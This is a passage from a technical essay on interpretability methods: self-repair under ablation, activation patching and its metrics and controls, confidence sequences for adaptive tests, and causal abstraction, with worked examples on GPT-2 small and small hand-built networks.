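The rest of self-repair could work in two ways. A backup might switch on when it loses the signal from the original component, or it might respond to that signal all the time, in proportion. Let $x$ be the original component, $m$ the later one and $y = x + m$ the output. A component that always responds could follow

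$$m = 1.4 - 0.7x.$$

If $x$ is normally 2, then $m = 0$ and $y = 2$. Removing $x$ raises $m$ to 1.4 and lowers $y$ to 1.4, so the later component restores 70% of the loss. A switch that stays at 0 until $x$ is removed and then jumps to 1.4 gives the same two results. At $x = 1$, however, the proportional component gives $y = 1.7$ and the switch gives $y = 1$.

Ahmad and colleagues used intermediate doses for this reason. Of the 81 later components they could test, 68 responded reliably to the dose: 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the original signal, and 16 reinforced it. In Gemma 2 9B, one late neuron went from lowering the margin of the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as they reversed the signal upstream. Components whose input weights more closely matched the output of the original neurons tended to respond more strongly (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), as we would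 expect if the connection is permanent. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked for it. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components.

If they are right, much of self-repair is compatible with Cartwright's conditions. The equations for $m$ and $y$ above are linear, and a tester who sets $x$ and $m$ together will find that each has a weight of 1 on $y$. Compensation then consists of two paths that partly cancel. Only the share that comes from normalisation or from true switches requires nonlinearity.

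Other recent work suggests that self-repair also occurs when components are weakened rather than removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied quantization, which weakens components by storing a model's numbers with less precision. The output again degraded less than the direct damage predicted. Weaker suppression of the answer by certain heads, the net response of the other components, and changes in normalisation together accounted for the difference to within a thousandth of a logit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in a vision model too. Comparison with random changes of the same size indicated that the compensation depended on what the removed block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

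### Why a null result is weak evidence

If removing a component doesn't change the network's output, the component may be irrelevant, but the nonlinear cases or self-repair could also explain the result. Each explanation calls for a different follow-up.

| Why removal may have had no effect | What could reveal the component's influence |
|---|---|
| Another component supplies the same thing. | Remove both together. |
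| A later component compensates. | Hold later components at their original values. |
| Something multiplies the component's output by zero on these prompts. | Try prompts on which the multiplier is not zero. |
| The component was already close to its replacement value. | Set it to a clearly different value. |
| Normalisation scales up what remains. | Hold the scaling factor fixed. |

The component $m$ in the linear example illustrates the fourth row. It is normally 0, so setting it to 0 does not change the output, even though it has the same weight on the output as $x$.

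Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general version of this point. In the intact model, a backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation, gradient and lack of effect when removed, yet differ completely once the primary component is gone. No score based only on those intact-model measurements can distinguish them.

Their main example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary". On average, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads act as backups. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. That excess doesn't prove the backups are switches, since the linear example also produces one: removing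 $x$ lowers the output by 0.6, removing $m$ doesn't lower it, and removing both lowers it by 2. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this same circuit behave as counterweights.

Gong and colleagues then measured how well different methods find the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. Their measure is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored 0.603, barely better than guessing. Ranking heads by how much their effect grows once the three primary heads are removed scored 0.941.

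The better method requires the researcher to already know the primary heads. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to about 0.40. McGrath and colleagues add that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal, so null results may be least reliable for the components that matter most. They also find that compensation is usually incomplete, so a sensitive measurement may still detect a small effect. A null result from removing a component together with its likely substitutes is stronger evidence that the component is irrelevant, but GPT-2 small alone has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples to try, and the substitute may not be a head.

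## How to intervene on activations and measure the effect

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a Spanish language model uses the gender it encodes at a noun to choose the ending of a later adjective. The prompts *mi copa está* ("my wine glass is") and *mi vaso está* ("my tumbler is") work well because *mi* has the same form for both genders and both objects can be full. The model should continue the first with *llena* and the second with *lleno*. The researcher can then follow these steps.

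1. State the claim as a prediction: "Giving the activation at *copa* in layer 10 a masculine value will lower the logit of *llena* relative to *lleno*." The prediction should also say what will stay the same, such as how strongly the model expects an adjective.
2. Choose the site: a unit, a direction, a subspace or a whole vector, at a particular layer and token position.
3. Choose the intervention, which means choosing the value to write in.
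4. Choose the output measure before seeing any results.
5. Add controls that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right.
6. Vary the context, with other nouns, adjectives and sentence structures.
7. Report the uncertainty, and say which prompts and interventions the estimate covers.

For the second step, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large sites, such as the whole vector at one layer and position, and then narrowing down to attention heads or neurons. The effect of an edit also depends on its layer and position. By layer 10, attention heads may already have copied the gender from *copa* to *está*, so replacing the activation at *copa* would have little effect, although the same edit at layer 5 would have changed the ending. Researchers therefore usually try all layers and positions before they test a specific claim.

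### What each intervention sets

Let $h$ be the activation at the chosen site.

| Intervention | New activation | Causal question | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Does the output depend on anything at this site? | Zero is far from the site's usual values. |
| Mean ablation | The average of $h$ over a reference set of inputs | Does the output depend on what varies across those inputs? | The reference inputs all share the concept's value. |
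| Resampled ablation | $h$ from a randomly chosen input | The same question, using an activation that really occurs | Many random inputs happen to share the concept's value. |
| Activation patching | $h$ from a chosen contrasting input | Does the output depend on the way these two inputs differ? | No closely matched second input exists. |
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | How far does a push along $v$ move the output? | The claim is about setting a concept to a definite value. |
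| Erasure | $h$ minus its component in a subspace | Does the output depend on the information there? | The subspace also carries other properties. |

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that replacing activations with a constant reveals every component that affects the output, whatever the reason. Zeroing a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely than "are" after a sentence about a dog, but that would teach us nothing general about how the model handles subject-verb agreement.

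Mean and resampled ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs. If every noun in the reference set is feminine, the average activation still encodes feminine gender, so the ablation leaves the hypothesised cause in place. If half the nouns are feminine, half the random donors match *copa* in gender and shouldn't change the ending, so the average effect will be about half of what masculine donors alone would produce.

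In activation patching, the researcher chooses what to test by choosing how two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. According to Mueller and colleagues, such a test misses every component that is insensitive to the chosen difference, even if the task requires that component.

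Erasure can only show that losing information changes the output. Millière and Buckner describe a variant that tests a more specific prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word is inside a relative clause, then moved BERT's vector for a masked verb to one side or the other of the probes' boundary. If BERT uses clause boundaries as linguistic theory suggests, moving the vector one way should increase subject-verb agreement errors and moving it the other way should reduce them, and general damage would be unlikely to produce both effects.

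### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain it. Researchers call the first "denoising" and the second "noising", even when the experiment involves no random noise.

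Restoring components in the corrupted run can identify different components than breaking them in the clean run. Suppose a component C is active only if both A and B are active, and all three are inactive in the corrupted run. Restoring only A or only B has no effect because the other is still inactive, so restoring one component at a time identifies only C. Breaking any one of the three in the clean run stops the behaviour, so breaking one at a time identifies them all. If C instead needs only one of A and B, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking just one of them has no effect. Such redundancy is common in real models.

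Even if restoring an activation is sufficient to recover an output, the model may need other components to compute that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring back "Prize", but the clean run needed the head and both words to compute that activation. In the extreme case, copying the entire final-layer vector at the last position completely restores any next-word prediction, so it doesn't help locate the computation behind it.

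Results from patching don't predict results from ablation either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values in the two runs, whereas the effect of removing it depends on its value in the run where it is removed. Suppose a component adds 3 to the output on both prompts. Patching it changes nothing, but zeroing it lowers the output by 3. If a component instead adds 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching its clean value into the corrupted run raises the output by 2, while zeroing it in that run changes nothing.

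Running both directions on the same components is therefore worthwhile. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for sets of attention heads and reports a trade-off between how well a set removes an effect and how well it recovers it. To confirm a hypothesised circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour, researchers can also corrupt everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit, including transfer to prompts not used to find it.

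### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of changing an input from $x$ to $x'$ is the resulting change in the output. The indirect effect through a component $Z$ is the change we get by leaving the input at $x$ and setting only $Z$ to the value it would have under $x'$. The direct effect is the change we get by changing the input to $x'$ while holding $Z$ at its value under $x$.

In the linear system from the discussion of Cartwright's theorem, where $H_1 = X$, $H_2 = 2H_1$ and $Y = H_1 + H_2$, changing $X$ from 1 to 2 raises $Y$ from 3 to 6, a total effect of 3. If $X$ stays at 1 and we set $H_2$ to 4, $Y$ is 5, so the indirect effect through $H_2$ is 2. If we change $X$ to 2 but hold $H_2$ at 2, $Y$ is 4, so the direct effect is 1.

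Papers also use "total", "direct" and "indirect" for the effects of a component, which can be confusing. If we raise $H_1$ from 1 to 2, its total effect on $Y$ is 3, of which 1 is direct and 2 goes through $H_2$. An ordinary patch therefore measures both the *indirect* effect of the input through the patched component and the *total* effect of that component. Readers have to check whether a paper is reporting the effect of the input or of the component.

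In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, so its direct effect on the logits is easy to isolate. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) edits the last vector before the final normalisation in the corrupted run, subtracting the component's corrupted output and adding its clean output. No later component can respond to this edit, so the resulting change in the logits is the direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

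Subtracting one route's effect from the total effect hides interactions between the routes. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ both copy $X$ and $Y = H_1 \cdot H_2$, then changing $X$ from 1 to 2 raises $Y$ by 3. Changing either copy alone raises $Y$ by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2. The remaining 1 occurs only when both copies change, but subtraction includes it in the effect of whichever route the researcher didn't measure.

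Path patching isolates the influence of one component on another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. To measure the route from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, saving the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and all other attention heads frozen at their original values. Record the value the receiver would now compute.
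3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

The difference in output between this last run and the original run is the effect of that route. The procedure recomputes the MLP layers in the second step, so the route includes any path from sender to receiver that passes through MLPs but not through another attention head.

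Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a two-layer network in which each layer adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input makes it possible to change one path at a time:

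$$G_T = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = 3a$, and compare the inputs 1 and 0. With all copies of the input set to 1, the output is 12. Setting only $x_3$, the copy that passes through both layers, to 0 lowers the output to 6, so that path contributes 6. Patching the output of $f_0$ to 0 everywhere would instead lower the output to 4. This drop of 8 includes the 6 from the path through both layers and the 2 that $f_0$ adds directly to the output.

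To score a hypothesis about which paths matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed a different input into all the other paths and measure the average absolute change in the model's performance. They divide this by the change when no path keeps its original input, and subtract the result from 1. The score is 100% if the supposedly irrelevant paths make no difference.

One test examined a well-known explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head helps the model predict "athan". The standard account is that a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head then looks for the token marked with "N". In a two-layer transformer trained on web text, the simplest version of this account scored 28%. Allowing the first layer's heads to pass on information about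 each token itself raised the score to 49%. The standard account was therefore partly right but omitted about half of what these heads responded to.

### Turning the output into a score

In the Spanish example, let the output score be the logit of *llena* minus the logit of *lleno*. Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt, and 2.5 on the corrupted prompt after a patch. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

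$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Scores can also be negative or above 1.

Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same run. If we assume for simplicity that the model gives almost all its probability to these two words, the probability of *llena* is 0.982 on the clean prompt, 0.119 on the corrupted one and 0.924 after the patch. For comparison, a second patch in the other direction might lower the clean score from 4 to 1.

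| Measure | Share restored by the first patch | Share destroyed by the second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Probability of *llena* | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Whether *llena* is the top answer | 1 | 0 |

The first site appears to have the whole effect and the second none if we look only at the top answer, but the logit difference shows that each contributes a substantial part. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among the common measures because components add to logits roughly linearly and the effect of a component that makes both endings more likely cancels out.

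The logit difference can still mislead. A patch that scrambles the model might make the two endings equally likely, for a logit difference of 0. In the corrupted run this counts as restoring (0 + 2)/6, or a third, of the effect, although the patch has restored nothing about gender. Checking each ending's logit or probability separately would expose the problem. A broader measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the whole output distribution with the clean one, so it counts any departure from normal behaviour as an error, even one unrelated to gender.

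Scoring only the first token of an answer can't distinguish *llena* from *lleno* if the model splits them into the same first token and different endings. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how a vision-language model reads numbers from bar charts, avoids this problem by adding the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

### Controls

If gender at *copa* affects the ending, some similar edits should make no difference. Each of the following controls addresses a different alternative explanation.

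As a control, the researcher replaces the edit along the gender direction with edits of the same size along, say, 200 random directions. If many of them change the ending as much, the size of the edit explains the result. Passing this control proves little by itself, because in a 4,096-dimensional space a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only about 1/64, so most random edits barely change anything the network uses. An edit of the same size along a direction for another property, such as singular versus plural, is a stricter control.

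One control is to patch from a donor that shares the concept's value. *Mi taza* ("my mug") is also feminine, so patching from it changes many details of the activation but not the gender, and the ending should stay *llena*. If this patch disrupts the ending about as much as a patch from the masculine *mi vaso*, the disruption probably comes from inserting a foreign activation rather than from changing the gender.

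A researcher can test several intervention strengths by moving the activation a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from its feminine to its masculine value. A steady shift in the logits across these steps is stronger evidence that the activation plays a causal role in ordinary processing than an effect that appears only beyond the natural range. Beyond that range, the network may be responding to unnatural activations.

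Outputs unrelated to gender should not change. A researcher might check whether the verb still agrees in number and whether the model can still complete sentences about other topics. *PatchBench* (2026) includes this kind of check in a benchmark for four steering methods. It starts from prompts on which a model failed, then measures how each method affects the model's outputs on similar prompts and on a general knowledge test. *PatchBench* calls steering "activation patching", so readers can't infer from that term alone what an experiment did.

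Experiments also need to vary the contrasting prompt, because a positive result on one contrast supports a claim about that contrast only. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is Mary. Replacing Mary with Alice finds components that represent the name's value. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes John the answer and moves the answer from second place to first, so this contrast finds components that represent either its value or its position. Swapping the two names throughout also makes John the answer but keeps the answer in second place, so this contrast finds components that represent value but not position.

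### Results that changed with the method

Meng and colleagues (2022) reported that language models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers, at the last word of the subject. They corrupted prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored clean activations. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with another real one, such as "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. The clear peak in the effect near layer 16 largely disappeared. Across settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with a replacement subject.

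One explanation is that the noise does more than remove the subject. In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers write the right name in the sentence about the drink. On clean prompts, they gave 0.58 of their attention to that name. After noise, they gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence and do not conclude that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak.

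Part of the peak also came from patching several neighbouring layers together. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint effect applies to the window as a whole, so dividing it among the layers isn't justified. Even a correct location may not be useful for editing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the layer where this method locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

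The output measure mattered too. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the right name's probability was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Patching one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it went undetected, although it was easy to detect with the logit difference. The choice of word to corrupt also mattered. Almost every technique found all three name movers when the first two names were corrupted, but none found more than one when the second "John" was corrupted. These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but a probability of 0.03 can't fall by more than 0.03 in a model of any size.

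Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how well the same circuit reproduces the full model when everything else is ablated. The original score was 87% of the model's logit difference. They obtained scores above 100% and below 0% by varying whether they ablated components or connections, used mean or resampled activations, and treated word positions separately. The version that ablated connections and treated positions separately was closest to the original hypothesis, and its median score was well above 100%.

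Some of the variation came from the method of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. On real prompts where the model's logit difference was small, the percentages reached the tens of thousands. The circuit also did better on one order of names than the other, so a good average hid many prompts on which it failed to match the model.

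Miller and colleagues argue that different ablation methods often measure different things, and a tiny transformer with known weights supports this. The model computes what share of the preceding characters are *x*, and one of its connections carries only information about position. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count when its activation is replaced with one from another input, because positions are the same for every input and the information is preserved. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

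A researcher could use zero ablation to study what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation to study what makes it output one of two names rather than the other. If the conclusion is meant to hold more generally, testing it with both methods takes little extra work. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

### Valid error bounds for tests that adapt

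Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running, and may stop once a 95% confidence interval clears a target or concentrate on the prompts that seem to cause failures. Both habits invalidate ordinary confidence intervals. Each extra check makes it more likely that the interval will clear the target by chance, and concentrating on failures makes the sample of prompts unrepresentative.

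Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, handles both. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$ and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

In place of a single interval, the method computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the allowed error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes. After $n$ tests, the interval extends on either side of the observed average by

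$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 tests, $b_n$ is 0.070. A researcher who had fixed the number of tests in advance and looked at the results only once could report 0.030, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

A second version, based on betting, is usually much narrower. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below $m$:

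$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\delta$, here 20 units, is at most 5%. The confidence sequence therefore excludes every $m$ for which the gambler's money has reached 20 units. It excludes false values sooner when the scores vary little.

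To allow a search for failures, Asiaee mixes the declared distribution with an adaptive one: $q_t = (1-\alpha)\Pi + \alpha\tilde{q}_t$. Asiaee then weights each score by $\Pi(I_t)/q_t(I_t)$ to correct for the biased sampling. For example, suppose severe interventions make up 10% of $\Pi$, and the adaptive part, with $\alpha = 0.3$, selects only those. Severe interventions then make up 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 37%, of the tests. Each severe test gets a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27, and each mild one gets 0.90/0.63 = 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the original $\theta$.

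Asiaee first applied the method to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and Asiaee tested whether it gave the same answer as the full network after matching swaps of activations between images. When each retained unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the best simplification agreed with the full network 69% of the time, so none met the 90% target. When the chance was 10%, the same simplification agreed 99% of the time. With betting, 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 with the simpler bound. The tighter bound could also distinguish two simplifications that differed by 0.033, because its margin was 0.016, while the simpler bound's was 0.067.

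The second experiment restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972, and the betting method gave a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. All the sets passed a target of 0.90 within 118 tests. The set of 13 needed 357 tests to pass 0.95, and the three name movers alone needed 840. High recovery from only three heads doesn't show that they are the whole mechanism, because their clean activations already reflect what earlier heads computed, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

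Clipping these scores can also raise their average. Asiaee's bounds need scores between 0 and 1, so the calculation counts negative recovery as 0 and recovery above 1 as 1. If a patch gives +0.4 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.2 after. Asiaee argues that clipping is justified because extreme values may reflect unnatural activations. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* does not clip its recovery scores. Reporting both the clipped and unclipped averages would show how much clipping changes the result.

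Searching for failures brought little benefit. In one comparison, showing that a simplification's agreement was below 70% took a median of 88 tests with ordinary random sampling, 118 with a sampler that learned from past failures, and 201 with one that favoured units with large outgoing weights. Certifying a good simplification at 90% took medians of 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 tests, respectively. Each sampler had only five runs, and the one that learned from failures needed fewer tests than random sampling in three of the five attempts to show low agreement. The weighting is mainly useful because it lets researchers who search for failures still report a valid average.

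In 500 simulated studies per setting, some of them with a check after every ten tests, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. This guarantee covers only sampling error, and the estimate also depends on how fidelity is scored. At a swap probability of 50%, fidelity was 0.674 when scored by simple agreement and 0.578 when scored by a clipped Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two intervals did not overlap, but both estimates were valid because the scores measure different quantities.

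The guarantee also applies only to a single claim chosen in advance. A researcher who scans all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one needs a correction, such as dividing the 5% error allowance by 144. With 1,000 tests per head and results checked only once, at the end, that correction widens each margin from 0.043 to 0.066. Asiaee recommends that anyone who skips the correction disclose that they chose the reported result after seeing the data.

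## Testing a whole hypothesised algorithm with causal abstraction

An activation can affect a network's output without playing the role a researcher hypothesised for it. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds the third to the subtotal. We also think a particular hidden unit holds the subtotal.

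If we set this unit to zero and the answer changes, we learn only that the unit affects the answer. We can test what the unit holds with a patch. We run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the unit's value, and insert it into a run on (1, 3, 5). The hypothesis predicts an output of 14, because the subtotal is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number is still 5. If the unit held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

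Causal abstraction extends this kind of test to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model and assigns part of the network to each variable. The researcher then makes matching interventions on the algorithm and the network and compares the results.

### When an algorithm describes a network

$\mathcal{L}$ denotes the network (low-level), and $\mathcal{H}$ denotes the algorithm (high-level). $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L})$ gives the values of all the network's variables when it runs, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$. The function $\tau$ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

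The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and make it on the algorithm, and we get the same values either way. This is the commuting condition. The interventions must also behave like ordinary overwriting: the order makes no difference when they target different variables, and a later intervention on the same variable cancels an earlier one.

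Exact transformation allows $\tau$ to compute each of the algorithm's variables from activations all over the network. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter. Each variable $X$ gets its own group of network variables, $\Pi_X$, and no two groups overlap. A function $\pi_X$ converts the activations in the group into a value of $X$. These functions together determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, so the condition becomes

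$$\tau_\pi(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega_\pi(i)})$$

for every $i$ that overwrites whole groups with values that the $\pi_X$ cover. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any such abstraction amounts to three operations: dropping the network variables that belong to no group, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish.

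Trained networks rarely keep each concept in its own units. *Abstraction under translation* therefore begins by re-describing the activations with an invertible function $T$, the alignment map. The algorithm is an abstraction under translation if some $T$ in an allowed class $\mathcal{C}$ makes it a constructive abstraction of the re-described network:

$$\tau_\pi\big(T(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))\big) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for some } T \in \mathcal{C}.$$

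Here $i$ may set a rotated coordinate, which changes many units at once, instead of setting individual units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger and colleagues) proposes this as the definition of a network implementing an algorithm. The strength of the claim depends on the limits on $\mathcal{C}$, because without any, nearly every network that solves a task would count as implementing every algorithm for it.

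Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on which definition of causal abstraction suits which purpose. The definitions above compare only the results of interventions. Lorenz and Tull add a stronger definition, which also requires each mechanism of the algorithm to correspond to a specific part of the network.

### Two causal conditions in one equation

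The commuting condition combines level invariance with conditional irrelevance. Suppose the algorithm computes its answer as $C = f(B_1, B_2)$. The condition requires this equation to stay true when we edit the network to set $B_1$ and $B_2$, separately or together, which is level invariance applied to the algorithm's variables instead of single activations.

Conditional irrelevance follows because many activation patterns can stand for the same value of $B_1$. If two edits $i$ and $i'$ use different patterns for the same value, then $\omega(i) = \omega(i')$, and so

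$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) = \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_{i'})).$$

The two edits must therefore have the same effect on everything the algorithm describes. Their effects can still differ in details that $\tau$ ignores, such as whether an output is 0.01 or 0.02 when the algorithm distinguishes only positive outputs from zero. An experiment that always uses the same activation pattern for each value tests invariance but not conditional irrelevance.

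### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a small hand-built network. It takes two pairs of inputs and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The pairs in (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) are alike, but those in (1, 0, 1, 1) are not. Psychologists have used versions of this task, with shapes or objects, to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals.

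The obvious algorithm has three steps. $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ records whether the second pair matches, and $C$ records whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same value.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and an output. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

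Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. On any ordinary run, $p$ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and $q$ is the same for the second. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output combines them with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big).$$

An output of zero means "alike", and a positive output means "not alike". The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be a slip, because two differing pairs would then give 1.98 and be wrongly labelled "not alike". *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs in its formula for a larger version of the network.

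We align the algorithm with the network by assigning $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, and count the first pair as matching if $h_1 = h_2$. We treat $h_3$, $h_4$ and $B_2$ the same way, and assign $Y$ to $C$. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | $Y$ | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike | Alike |
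| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Alike | Alike |

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), $Y$ is 0.01, so the network answers "not alike". We then patch $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the input (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair matches. Both units become 0, $Y$ falls to 0, and the answer changes to "alike". The algorithm predicts this, because we have changed $B_1$ to "same" and $B_2$ was already "same".

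With inputs of 0 and 1, there are 4,096 ways to choose a base input and separate source inputs for the two hidden pairs. We do not have to try them all, because $Y$ depends on the hidden units only through $p$ and $q$, so every patch leads to one of the four rows above. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs. Conditional irrelevance also holds, because $(h_1, h_2)$ can be (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the first pair differs, and both give $p = 1$.

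### Where the match fails

The match breaks down if the inputs can be any numbers. When both pairs differ and $p$ is larger than $q$, the output simplifies to

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.01p - 1.99q),$$

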